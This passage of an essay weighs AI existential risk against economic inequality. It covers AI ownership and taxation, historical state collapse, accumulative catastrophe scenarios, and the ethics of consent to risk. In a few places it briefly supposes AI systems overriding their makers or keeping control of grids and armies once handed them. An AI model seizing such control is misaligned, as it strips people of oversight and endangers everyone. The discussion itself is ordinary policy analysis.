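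If these critics are right, inequality among people becomes permanent only in the unusual case where the owners of AI keep control of it while everyone else loses control over the owners. If the owners lose control of AI, AIs decide what happens, and the distribution of wealth among humans hardly matters. If everyone else keeps control over the owners, voters can redistribute the wealth. Mowshowitz expects a democracy to tax extreme fortunes heavily in that case, and Alexander thinks it quite likely. Voters who tolerate billionaires because capitalism brings growth may be less willing to tolerate immortal billionaires when the economy no longer depends on them.

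In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and universal abundance. His earlier reasoning suggests that it may be more likely than that. He thought AI companies would always have an interest in telling their systems to obey the company, and governments in telling them to obey the government. If those instructions worked, a few people would control the most powerful machines in the world. Whether they became oligarchs would then depend on whether elections, courts and rivals could stop them, and their machines could help them overcome those obstacles.

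### Taxing and sharing the machines

If people keep control of AI, they could share the proceeds in several ways. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these in a model that assumes no AI takeover. In the model, production needs hardware, such as computers and robots, and thinking to direct it, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, its owners can copy it onto any suitable hardware. Hardware is then scarcer than thinking, so nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the hardware.

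This is a problem for a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Such a tax could reduce inequality for a while, because few people own AI companies. But as the share of income that goes to AI software falls towards zero, the tax would collect less and less. The prediction depends on reasonably strong competition, since a company with the only superintelligence could probably charge a great deal for it indefinitely.

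A tax on capital income lasts longer. Suppose all income comes from capital and the Gini is 0.95. If the government took half of everyone's income and paid it out equally, without changing anyone's behaviour, the Gini would fall to 0.475, not far above America's present 0.42 before redistribution. Ending poverty would take much less redistribution. If the world's average income grew a hundredfold, 1% of it, shared equally, would give every person on Earth today's average of about €1,200 a month.

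The owners would still have their capital, though, and could use it to lobby for a lower tax. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself, alongside basic incomes that rise with income from capital. People should not be able to sell or accumulate these shares. Otherwise those in need of cash would sell, and within a generation or two a few buyers might own most of the shares again.

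In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Land and energy are also attractive to tax because land cannot move abroad and electricity is easy to meter. But as long as only about 5% of income goes to natural resources, taxing them cannot raise more than that.

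One well-known problem with taxes on capital is that investors can move their money elsewhere, and full automation makes this easier because a robot factory needs no local workers. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new money in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. They conclude that a capital tax would need strong international agreement, which they expect to become harder to get.

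The other problem is that people may save less, so fewer machines get built. Albrecht points out that this would lower wages while workers still need machines to be productive. Growiec and colleagues discuss research that favours consumption taxes for that period, because these taxes discourage investment less. Mowshowitz objects that taxing human consumption leaves AIs untaxed and so helps them displace people faster. A government could reasonably start with consumption taxes and move to shared ownership of capital as wages declined.

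Redistribution may have to start early, because workers who can still strike have a better chance of winning a share of the machines than people whose labor nobody needs. Some existing arrangements have also proved fragile. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with all further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander recounts that it announced plans to change that structure in December 2024.

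### Would an aligned superintelligence end inequality anyway?

An aligned AI would make people more equal only if its makers or users wanted it to. If a billionaire wanted to remain the richest person in the world, a superintelligence that faithfully served him would be aligned, and it would be very good at helping him do so.

Alexander considers a more generous kind of alignment, in which superintelligences rule like benevolent gods and level out human differences, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. He isn't optimistic, because each company would have to tell its AI to follow the AI's own moral judgement instead of the company's orders. Even a selfless company might hesitate, because nobody can be sure that an AI's values are good, and an AI that overrides its makers for the sake of equality might also override them for a much worse reason.

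So the *settlement* reading of the claim, on which success with AI also solves every other problem, is doubtful for inequality. A superintelligence could remove many practical obstacles to reducing inequality, for example by finding hidden assets or checking that every country keeps to a tax treaty. It could also end poverty by making everyone richer. But people disagree about how equal a society should be, and a tool that carries out their wishes doesn't resolve that disagreement. The people who controlled the superintelligence would probably settle it in their own favour unless somebody else could stop them.

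### How bad would it be if everyone were rich?

Many people would accept permanent inequality in exchange for abundance. Mowshowitz writes that if he had a thousand times what he has now, and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died, he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies. Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had every material thing they wanted.

How much harm permanent inequality would do depends partly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. Suppose average income rises a thousandfold, but the richest 1% get 99% of it. Everyone else still has about ten times today's average income. If each doubling of income adds 0.3 points to life satisfaction, as in the earlier calculation, sharing everything equally would raise the average by about two points out of ten, compared with a third of a point in today's world. On this assumption, permanent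 inequality would keep life satisfaction far lower than it could be, even though nobody was poor. If extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing, as in Jones's main examples, inequality would barely lower life satisfaction. Nobody has data on people with such incomes, so the case for either conclusion is weak.

Material comfort also does not settle who holds power. Mowshowitz himself says that people are often right to beware of inequality because it leads to power. A person with ten times today's average income could still lose it if the few people who controlled the machines decided to stop providing it.

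Another concern is that a comfortable future may fall far short of what is possible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates *surviving*, the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, how good the future is if it does. He supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

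The figures are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, and nobody knows how to guarantee an ideal future. He considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his approach and concludes only that improving the future deserves roughly the same priority as surviving. But a small improvement would be enough to support that conclusion, since raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk.

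Concentrated ownership could make such an improvement less likely. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the same series, argues that even an abundant future could contain moral catastrophes, because only a narrow range of futures are really good. One way to reach such a future would be for some people to recognize what is best and bargain with everyone else to bring it about. Suppose one person in a hundred can recognize it. If billions of people own a share of the future, tens of millions of those owners will recognize what is best and have something to bargain with. If ten people picked at random own everything, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will recognize it.

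In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims on space, some buy up others' galaxies, and a permanent underclass develops that is rich by the standards of 2026. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable downside. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* replies that the underclass exists because people can trade their claims for assets on Earth, and that allowing this trade is a choice. A ban would limit people's freedom to use what they own, but without one, a single generation could sell claims that all its descendants would otherwise have inherited.

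If the permanent owners used their galaxies badly enough, they would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, even if everyone were alive and well fed. That would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here. Wealth inequality would then no longer be the smaller problem, because it would be how AI caused the catastrophe.

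## Does inequality make a catastrophe from AI more likely?

Inequality could also matter in the nearer term, by making societies worse at preventing a catastrophe. It would then be an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses this term for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, even if it isn't itself an existential catastrophe. A common example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could push governments to build and use weapons that would.

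Someone who makes this objection can accept that AI could decide humanity's whole future and deny only that inequality is a separate, smaller problem. If inequality raises the risk from AI, then reducing it is partly work on AI safety, and it makes little sense to rank the two problems as if they were independent.

### Why a more equal society might be safer

Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, compare good public institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against nearly all infections, unlike handwashing, which prevents only particular ones. They think a competent and trusted government would deal better with AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, as well as dangers nobody has thought of yet, and that inequality weakens this general defence. They consider inequality in income after taxes and transfers within rich countries, and leave aside wealth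 and the gaps between countries.

One way inequality could make a catastrophe more likely is by making government work less well. Where incomes are very unequal, the rich may be able to shape laws and public spending in their own interests. People may also trust each other and their government less, and so be less willing to pay for things that benefit everyone. Several studies link inequality to worse institutions, although bad institutions also cause inequality. The economist Matthew Kahn found that more equal countries had fewer deaths in natural disasters than less equal countries with similar GDP. This is some of the most direct evidence that Schmidt and Juijn have, but it concerns how well countries cope after a disaster. A hostile superintelligence might leave no time to cope, so prevention matters much more.

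Inequality may also make a catastrophe more likely by polarising politics. Polarisation makes violent conflict more likely, and countries in conflict take more risks with dangerous technology. Over some periods the correlation between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives is as high as 0.95, but any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly, even if neither causes the other. Schmidt and Juijn accept that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both.

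They also suggest that equal societies encourage solidarity, which could help humanity become wise enough, before a technology arrives, to handle it. They note that greater inequality in rich countries is now associated with higher carbon emissions. Climate change could add to the risk of conflict, but its connection with AI is remote.

Economic growth complicates the argument. An OECD study by Federico Cingano found that when a rich country's income Gini falls by 0.01, its economy tends to grow about 0.15 percentage points faster each year. Other studies contradict this finding. If Cingano is right, reducing inequality could bring dangerous technology sooner and leave less time to make it safe, but it could also make countries richer and more willing to cooperate. Schmidt and Juijn can't say which effect is larger.

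Inequality may even help in one respect, because very rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn answer that a moderate reduction in income inequality would leave plenty of rich donors. They are probably right, but this also implies that such a reduction would do little to the largest fortunes.

Schmidt and Juijn call the long-term part of their argument somewhat speculative. They explain that they have to rely on weaker evidence because researchers can't ethically run experiments on human extinction. Together, this evidence gives a modest reason to think that equality lowers the risk, but it doesn't show by how much.

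### Three hundred dead states

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025), a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studies why states and empires have fallen over the past five thousand years. His "Goliaths" are societies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. States have lasted 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres have lasted only 155.

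*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes a dataset of 300 states that Kemp compiled. A state's risk of ending seems to rise for its first 200 years and then stay high. According to Kemp, signs of growing inequality appeared before almost every decline or collapse. As elites competed for status, they took more from everyone else, until a rebellion, a drought or an invasion brought down a society that had become too weak to recover.

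One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses began to differ, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient doubled in three centuries. Within a few more centuries everyone had left.

The pattern of inequality rising before collapse is suggestive, but it would appear even if inequality did no harm. If Scheidel is right that inequality tends to grow in stable times until a disaster reduces it, then nearly every collapse will follow a rise in inequality, whatever caused the collapse. A survey of 28 pre-modern states, which Kemp cites in the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025), found that inequality averaged 77% of the maximum possible without people starving. When almost every state is very unequal,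 high inequality in the ones that fell is weak evidence that it contributed to their fall.

A better test would compare equal and unequal societies that suffered the same shock. Kemp says the more equal ones often survived environmental shocks, which is the kind of evidence that would support his theory. But the records are poor. Most historical data cover wages rather than wealth, and Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia have left no trace in the records.

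Kemp acknowledges that most states didn't end in a collapse of their whole society, and that many historians now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse". He also argues that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, he says, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and they grew taller again after the empire fell.

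Historians were arguing about Rome long before his book. The history magazine Origins describes how scholars stressed continuity for decades before popular writers insisted that the fall was a catastrophe. The commentator David Frum summarises books by two of these writers, Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historian's blog series, finds a good deal of continuity in language and religion but a more complex picture for cities and politics. Taller skeletons don't settle whether the fall was catastrophic either, because when a collapse kills many people, the survivors have more land each and may eat better.

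### From a region to the world

No past collapse was global or ended humanity. When Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi, lost half its people in about fifty years, many of them could walk away. Kemp thinks people would have nowhere to go today, because everyone depends on the same trade, power and communications. He also thinks a modern collapse would hurt ordinary people far more. Somalis gained in some ways when a brutal regime fell in 1991, but if the Danish state collapsed, Danes would lose working hospitals, pensions and schools.

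This makes a modern collapse more frightening, but it also makes past collapses a worse guide to it. Kemp has hundreds of cases of regional collapse and none of global collapse. His cases can help show whether unequal governments handle shocks badly, but not whether an unequal world is more likely to build a superintelligence it can't control, because none of the societies he studied had to decide whether to build one.

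### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The history is more relevant if AI does its damage slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, in which one overwhelming event such as an AI takeover ends humanity or its prospects, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually make society less resilient. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

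She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and criminals break into networks of household devices. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

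Inequality clearly contributes to this scenario. A family with savings can get through a month without wages, and people who trust their government are more likely to accept rationing than to loot. Kasirzadeh argues that regulators who deal with propaganda, unemployment and cyberattacks separately may miss how these problems make each other worse.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But Covid-19 shows only that a crisis can spread quickly. Economies recovered, partly because the same connections let countries share vaccines. To be existential, the collapse in 2040 would have to be permanent, and the scenario includes no reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

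A slow decline could become permanent if it led to a sudden takeover. Frightened governments might hand their power grids and armies to AI systems because nobody trusted the people in charge, and a misaligned system might then keep control. In that case, Kasirzadeh's two kinds of catastrophe would be two stages of a single catastrophe.

To guard against a decisive catastrophe, she recommends international monitoring and strict control of the most advanced AI, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. To guard against an accumulative one, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Critics could object that nobody can predict how so many harms will interact, but she thinks this is a reason to monitor them. She admits that researchers don't yet know which warning signs to look for.

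### Is the danger wealth or power?

Kemp assigns blame more directly. In the Guardian interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025), he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on a very small number of secretive, rich and powerful groups. At the Fairness Foundation's event, he summarised the problem as "few hands, global consequences". He said that two countries hold 85% of the world's nuclear weapons and that three firms dominate AI.

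These figures show that control over dangerous technology is concentrated, but not that unequal wealth is the cause. The Soviet Union abolished most private fortunes and still built the largest nuclear arsenal in history. Splitting three leading AI companies into thirty, with ten times as many owners, would spread the wealth more widely, but it might also create more competitors in a race, and thirty companies are harder to inspect than three.

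Kemp partly anticipates this. He distinguishes economic, political, military and informational power, and thinks that limiting wealth alone won't protect democracy. He still suggests capping wealth at $10 million per person. A cap would stop any one billionaire from controlling an AI company, but a company with a million small shareholders could race just as hard if they all wanted higher returns.

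The kind of inequality matters too. Cingano found that growth suffered when the poorest 40% fell behind, but found no such effect when the very rich pulled further ahead. If the danger from AI comes from the political influence of a few companies, raising low wages would do little to reduce it. Robeyns (2025), in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, argues that policymakers should look at the whole distribution, including extreme wealth, and not only at poverty. She is writing about sustainable development, but her advice fits this argument about AI better than a general call for more equal incomes does.

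A company's power may come more from how many people use its services than from large fortunes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe what happened in 2021 when Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The companies could do this because millions of Australians used their services every day, which a wealth tax on the companies' founders would not have changed.

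### How much would a feasible reform lower the risk?

Nobody has measured how much inequality adds to the risk from AI, so any estimate has to start from guesses. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years is 10%, which is Ord's estimate as cited by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Suppose also that making incomes within rich countries perfectly equal would cut this risk by a fifth, and that smaller reductions in inequality would cut it proportionally less.

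Perfect equality isn't feasible, but governments could take another 10% of everyone's income and share it out equally. If nobody changed their behaviour, this would lower a Gini of 0.40 to 0.36. That would be a very large reform by the standards of any recent government. On these assumptions, it would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.8%. But trust and institutions change slowly, and if only a quarter of the benefit came before superintelligence, the risk would fall to 9.95%, a reduction of one chance in 2,000.

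That would still save four million expected lives among people now alive. But campaigners first have to win. If a $1 billion campaign had a 1% chance of bringing about the reform in all rich countries, which seems generous, it would lower the risk by one in 200,000. In the Global Priorities Institute's illustration, $1 billion of alignment research lowers it by one in 100,000. Changing one guess at a time gives these results:

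| Change in the assumptions | Reduction in risk from a $1 billion campaign | Compared with $1 billion of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200,000 | Half as much |
| The whole benefit comes in time | 1 in 50,000 | Twice as much |
| The campaign has a 5% chance | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 times as much |
| Perfect equality would cut the risk by only a twentieth | 1 in 800,000 | An eighth as much |
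| The campaign has a 0.1% chance | 1 in 2,000,000 | A twentieth as much |

The table relies on too many guesses to be a basis for choosing which to fund. It does show that, even if there is a link between inequality and catastrophe, redistribution is a good way to reduce the risk only if the link is strong, the campaign has a reasonable chance of success, and there is enough time.

The most serious difficulty may be that reducing inequality takes too long to affect the risk from AI. Schmidt and Juijn wrote in their 2021 working paper that an intelligence explosion was "still some time away", but in the published version they wrote that it might be, "or not". A tax reform might rebuild trust or improve institutions in time if superintelligence is thirty years away, but a reform passed in 2027 would have almost no chance of doing so if the forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human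 researchers that year are right.

The reform would also have benefits unrelated to AI. On the scale used earlier for people now alive, a fall in the Gini from 0.40 to 0.36 would be worth roughly as much to the people of those countries as removing a 1% chance that they all die, if production didn't fall. This is about twenty times the assumed reduction in AI risk. Anyone who counts only people now alive should therefore judge the reform mainly by its ordinary effects and treat the risk from AI as a small additional reason to support it.

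### What research alone can't fix

The comparison assumes that somebody will use what alignment researchers discover. Suppose they find a method that delays each new model by six months. It would halve the 10% risk if every leading lab adopted it, but would do nothing if even one refused. If there is a 40% chance that all the labs adopt it, the risk falls to 8%. Raising that chance to 60% would reduce the risk to 7% without any new science.

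A lab might refuse to adopt a safety method because it fears losing to a rival. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that competition between states, or between a state and a company, could discourage safety precautions in this way. No algorithm can remove that competitive pressure by itself, but even labs that cooperate would need research to produce the method in this example.

Kemp similarly argues from history that we have to deal with whatever drives arms races. He calls technical solutions such as controllable AI "useful yet short-termist". Diplomacy that began in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80%, but the stockpiles are growing again and countries have begun new arms races with algorithms and drones.

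The same example also counts against making equality the first step. The United States agreed to those cuts while its wealth was becoming more concentrated, and the cuts lowered the number of warheads for decades. A treaty that requires every lab to use the safer method would deal directly with the race, even if both countries were very unequal. Making both countries more equal might not stop the race if they still distrusted each other.

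The reply is strongest where concentrated wealth prevents such rules from passing. If AI companies can spend enough on lobbying to defeat every safety law, people who want those laws have to reduce the companies' influence first. But limits on lobbying and political donations would do this more directly, and probably sooner, than a general redistribution of income.

Kemp's favourite remedy is also more specific than redistribution. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports that, at an event there in April 2026, he suggested giving juries of ordinary citizens, briefed by experts, a say in existential decisions about technology. He believes that a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have refused to allow the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because some physicists had warned that it might ignite the atmosphere. Such juries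 could start work before society becomes more equal. But an American jury couldn't stop a laboratory in China, so governments would still need an international agreement.

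## Does a threat to everyone come before questions of justice?

Kemp's juries might make a catastrophe less likely, and consulting ordinary citizens is also fair because they too would die if the technology went wrong. Fairness may also be a reason not to rank AI above inequality. Someone can accept that AI threatens everybody, and that sharing wealth more equally would hardly reduce the threat, but still deny that the larger problem has to come first. Socialists debated a similar question about nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and historians later debated one about climate change.

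### Nuclear weapons

In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the British historian E. P. Thompson (1980) used "exterminism" for whatever in a society's economy, politics and ideology pushes it towards mass killing. He saw it in both superpowers. Laboratories, arms makers and officials on each side kept going because the other side did, and he expected a collision within two decades. Thompson disagreed with Marxists who called the bomb a class question, writing that exterminism "is not a 'class issue': it is a human issue". He thought only a very broad alliance could stop it, including churches, trade unions, ecologists and Eastern European dissidents, and that its members would have to put their other differences second. Yudkowsky and Soares give opponents of superintelligence much the same advice.

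Thompson expected a nuclear war to destroy the civilisation of the Northern Hemisphere, but thought Australia, Argentina and South Africa might survive fairly undamaged, so he did not quite mean all humans.

The critic Raymond Williams, in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, welcomed the new campaigns but asked what became of "the rest of our politics" if they took absolute priority. Thompson had described an arms race with its own momentum, but Williams pointed out that governments had deliberately sought the bomb, during a war in which they were already burning cities, and had kept developing new weapons since. He also asked which campaign should have priority. One wanted Britain to disarm alone, another wanted to remove nuclear weapons from all of Europe, and a third backed disarmament through the United Nations. Repeating how terrible a nuclear war would be could not settle the choice,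 because supporters of deterrence agreed and concluded that their own side needed more missiles.

Other critics doubted that a common danger would produce common action. *Socialist Worker*, a revolutionary newspaper, argued in *An Open Letter to EP Thompson* (1981) that everyone in a factory may have an interest in safety, but the owners don't provide it until the workers force them to. Mike Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, traced the Cold War to global class struggle and thought it would have happened without the bomb. But he accepted that either side could misjudge its own interests, and that with hydrogen bombs such a mistake could destroy both. So Davis agreed with Thompson about who was in danger but not about the cause, and he wanted the peace movement to oppose American interventions in the Third World as well as the arms race.

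In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap the cruise missiles and SS-20s that Thompson had campaigned against. America was still capitalist and the Communist Party still ruled in Moscow, so governments could reduce the danger without first settling the conflict behind it. But the agreement owed a good deal to a new Soviet leadership, which fits Williams's view that weapons depend on people's choices.

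Rivals build AI, like nuclear weapons, partly because they fear each other. Williams's question about which campaign deserves priority also applies, because someone who fears a hostile superintelligence may want to ban the technology or may want their own country to build an obedient one first. Thompson wrote that exterminism has no victim to exploit and only "confronts an equal". AI companies also compete with their equals, but unlike missiles, their products can earn profits for investors and could take away the livelihoods of other people, such as office workers. Questions of wealth would therefore be harder to keep out of a treaty on AI than they were to keep out of a treaty on missiles.

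### Climate change

In *The Climate of History* (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that critiques of capitalism could not fully explain what climate change means for humanity. He accepted that industrial capitalism had caused the crisis and that warming would make inequality worse. But he argued that human life also depends on a narrow range of temperatures, which was stable long before capitalism or socialism existed. The rich can save themselves in an ordinary economic crisis, but in the climate crisis, he wrote, there are "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged", and he cited fires in wealthy Californian neighbourhoods as an example.

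Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, replied that the rich do have lifeboats. Hurricane Katrina did not affect black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans equally, and rising seas threaten Bangladesh far more than the Netherlands. They also objected to blaming the human species as a whole for climate change. A small class of British factory owners introduced steam power without consulting the rest of humanity. By 2008 the rich countries, with 19% of the world's people, had emitted 73% of the carbon dioxide released since 1850.

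Chakrabarty (2014), in *Climate and Capital*, answered the point about blame by imagining a world with the same population and the same cheap fossil fuel, but with prosperity evenly spread. That world would be fairer but have a worse climate. Malm and Hornborg's own figures support his argument. They attribute half of emissions to the richest 7% of people, so if everyone emitted as much as the average member of that group, total emissions would be about seven times as high. But this assumes that everyone becomes rich. If people shared existing income equally, emissions might change much less.

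Chakrabarty qualified his claim that there would be no lifeboats for the rich in his contribution to Robert Emmett and Thomas Lekan's collection *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016). He agreed that the poor suffer more now and will in the near future, but he thought runaway warming would not spare the rich. He also found it odd that scholars on the left shared some rich people's assumption that money will always buy a way out.

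Whether the rich can escape a disaster depends on how bad it gets. Money protects people from a metre of sea-level rise but might not protect them from the collapse of agriculture. Similarly, people with shares in AI companies will be well protected if AI mainly destroys jobs, but their wealth won't save them if it kills everyone. Even a bunker might not help, because a hostile superintelligence could look for survivors.

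AI also resembles climate change in that the catastrophe would probably be unintended. Chakrabarty contrasted warming with nuclear war, which he thought would have been a conscious decision. But Malm and Hornborg's objection to blaming humanity is even stronger for AI. Billions of people burn fuel, although in very unequal amounts, whereas a handful of companies build the most advanced models. It is misleading to say that "humanity" is gambling with superintelligence when most people have no part in the decision.

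### Can enough small benefits outweigh one person's suffering?

The argument from size adds up benefits to different people, and some philosophers think this has limits. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped under fallen equipment and getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him now by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait until it ends. With enough viewers, the total loss of enjoyment would exceed his pain. Scanlon thinks the colleagues should still free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

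Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, and each would have a complaint at least as strong as that of almost anyone harmed by inequality. Many philosophers who refuse to add up trivial complaints, such as missing part of a football match, will add up complaints of similar strength. On that view, there is no reason to ignore the number of deaths.

Their objection is stronger when the reduction in risk is small. In the earlier illustration, $1 billion of alignment research lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in 100,000, the same size as the risk that each worker in another example wanted $100 to accept. A girl who will certainly die without an operation has a much stronger complaint than anyone who would miss out on such a small reduction in risk. On this view, she should get the operation even if the research would save more lives on average.

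It also matters whether anyone will be harmed. Suppose smoke from a factory gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-100,000 chance of dying. About 80,000 people will almost certainly die, though nobody can say which ones. If AI instead has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is the same, but almost certainly nobody will die. Someone who thinks only actual victims have a complaint has more reason to stop the smoke. Poverty is like the smoke in this respect, because people are already dying of it.

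But this reasoning also weakens the case for many ways of helping the poor. If a bed net costs $5 and it takes $4,000 to save a life, about one net in 800 prevents a death. A child who would get a net has a stronger complaint than someone who would gain a one-in-100,000 chance of being saved by alignment research, but a far weaker one than the girl who needs an operation. The case for a wealth tax that gives each citizen an extra $20 a year would be weaker still.

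Judging each small project separately can also give a bad overall result. Suppose 2,000 such projects would together cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. They would cost $2 trillion, or $250 for each person alive, and would raise everyone's chance of surviving by one in 50. Many people would gladly pay $250 for that, although someone living on $700 a year might not be able to. If we reject every project because it reduces the risk by only one in 100,000, we lose the whole improvement. Limits on adding up benefits are therefore a better reason for one donor to help a sick child than for a whole society to neglect a large risk.

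### What people are owed

A different objection is that inequality isn't just a bad state of affairs. At least some of it wrongs people.

Suppose a factory owner owes fifty employees $4,000 each in unpaid wages. He gives the $200,000 to a malaria charity instead and saves fifty lives. He has probably done more good than if he had paid the wages, but his employees can still complain that the money was theirs. If much of the world's wealth comes from slavery, conquest or laws that the rich wrote for themselves, the poor may have the same complaint about philanthropists who spend their fortunes on AI safety. Malm and Hornborg say, for example, that investment in steam power was profitable partly because of slavery, the exploitation of British workers and the depopulation of the Americas.

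A libertarian could accept this argument about stolen property while rejecting economic equality as a goal. But the argument covers only inequality that comes from wrongdoing, and nobody knows how much inequality that is. If two sisters earn the same wages and one saves while the other travels, they end up with unequal wealth, but neither owes the other anything. Egalitarians often make the broader claim that institutions are unjust if they leave some people much worse off than they need to be, however the gap arose. On that view, the poor have a complaint against those institutions even if no rich person stole from them.

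The employees are being wronged now, whatever happens later, while an AI that might kill them may never exist. But that difference doesn't settle whether the injustice or the risk should come first. The employees would presumably want both their wages and protection from being killed, and someone who ignored a serious threat to their lives would hardly be treating them justly.

### Who agreed to the risk?

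A company that builds a dangerous AI exposes everybody to the danger but gives most of the profits to a few. Suppose 1,000 people own or run the company and its project has a 1% chance of killing all humans. The expected number of deaths is ten among those people and 80 million among everyone else. The company would have a poor claim to decide alone whether to take that risk, even if its managers judged the odds correctly.

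Unlike tobacco executives who don't smoke, the managers would die too, which suggests that they either consider the risk small or think the project is worth it. But sharing the risk doesn't give them permission to impose it on others. A drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers even though he risks his own life too.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery leaves out consent. A patient may reasonably accept a large risk of death to escape a fatal illness, but a surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would commit a serious wrong even if the operation succeeded. Superintelligence would expose eight billion people to the risk at once. Some would accept it and others would not, but nobody could opt out.

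In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating godlike AI at all. They thought this question should come before any discussion of what rules such an AI ought to follow.

Consent can't mean that everyone has a veto, though. Aeroplanes occasionally fall on people who never agreed to air travel, and few of us think this makes flying unjust. The risk is tiny, most people benefit at some point, governments regulate the airlines, and victims or their families can claim compensation. A project with a 1% chance of killing everyone would fail to meet most of these conditions, and if it did kill everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A national vote wouldn't solve the problem either, because even if every American voted for the project, about 95% of the people it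 endangered would have had no say.

Supporters of faster AI can reply that delay has victims too. If superintelligence would cure old age, many older people might die under a ban who would otherwise have lived, and they haven't consented to that. The strength of this reply depends on whether killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and most people think it usually is. Anyone who thinks only the outcome matters will want to compare the expected deaths on each side, as Bostrom does.

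The demand for consent makes AI risk a question of justice, as inequality is. If AI killed everyone, the poorer half of the world would die too. These people own almost nothing, so they have little to gain as shareholders, and few of them have any influence over the companies involved. Someone who speaks for the poor therefore has to treat extinction as a problem for the poor as well as the rich. A poor farmer has at least as strong a complaint against a company that risks her life without her consent as against one that avoids its taxes.

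Considering justice also changes what people should do about AI. A company that takes a 5% chance of killing everyone poses as large a threat as an asteroid with a 5% chance of doing so, but only the company is wronging anyone. Someone who considers only the size of the threat might let the company continue if the expected benefits were large enough, or might fund research to make its product safer. If they cared about consent, they would first demand that the company stop until the public had agreed. The concern for justice that leads some people to put inequality first could therefore support much stricter rules on AI than weighing its risks against its benefits would.

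### Does talk of superintelligence serve its builders?

Some critics think this concern for humanity is a way for companies to gain power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan finds it telling that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are also trying to build it. He calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" with little basis in scientific consensus. In his view, people who accept that it is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and leave a small group of technologists to determine the future.

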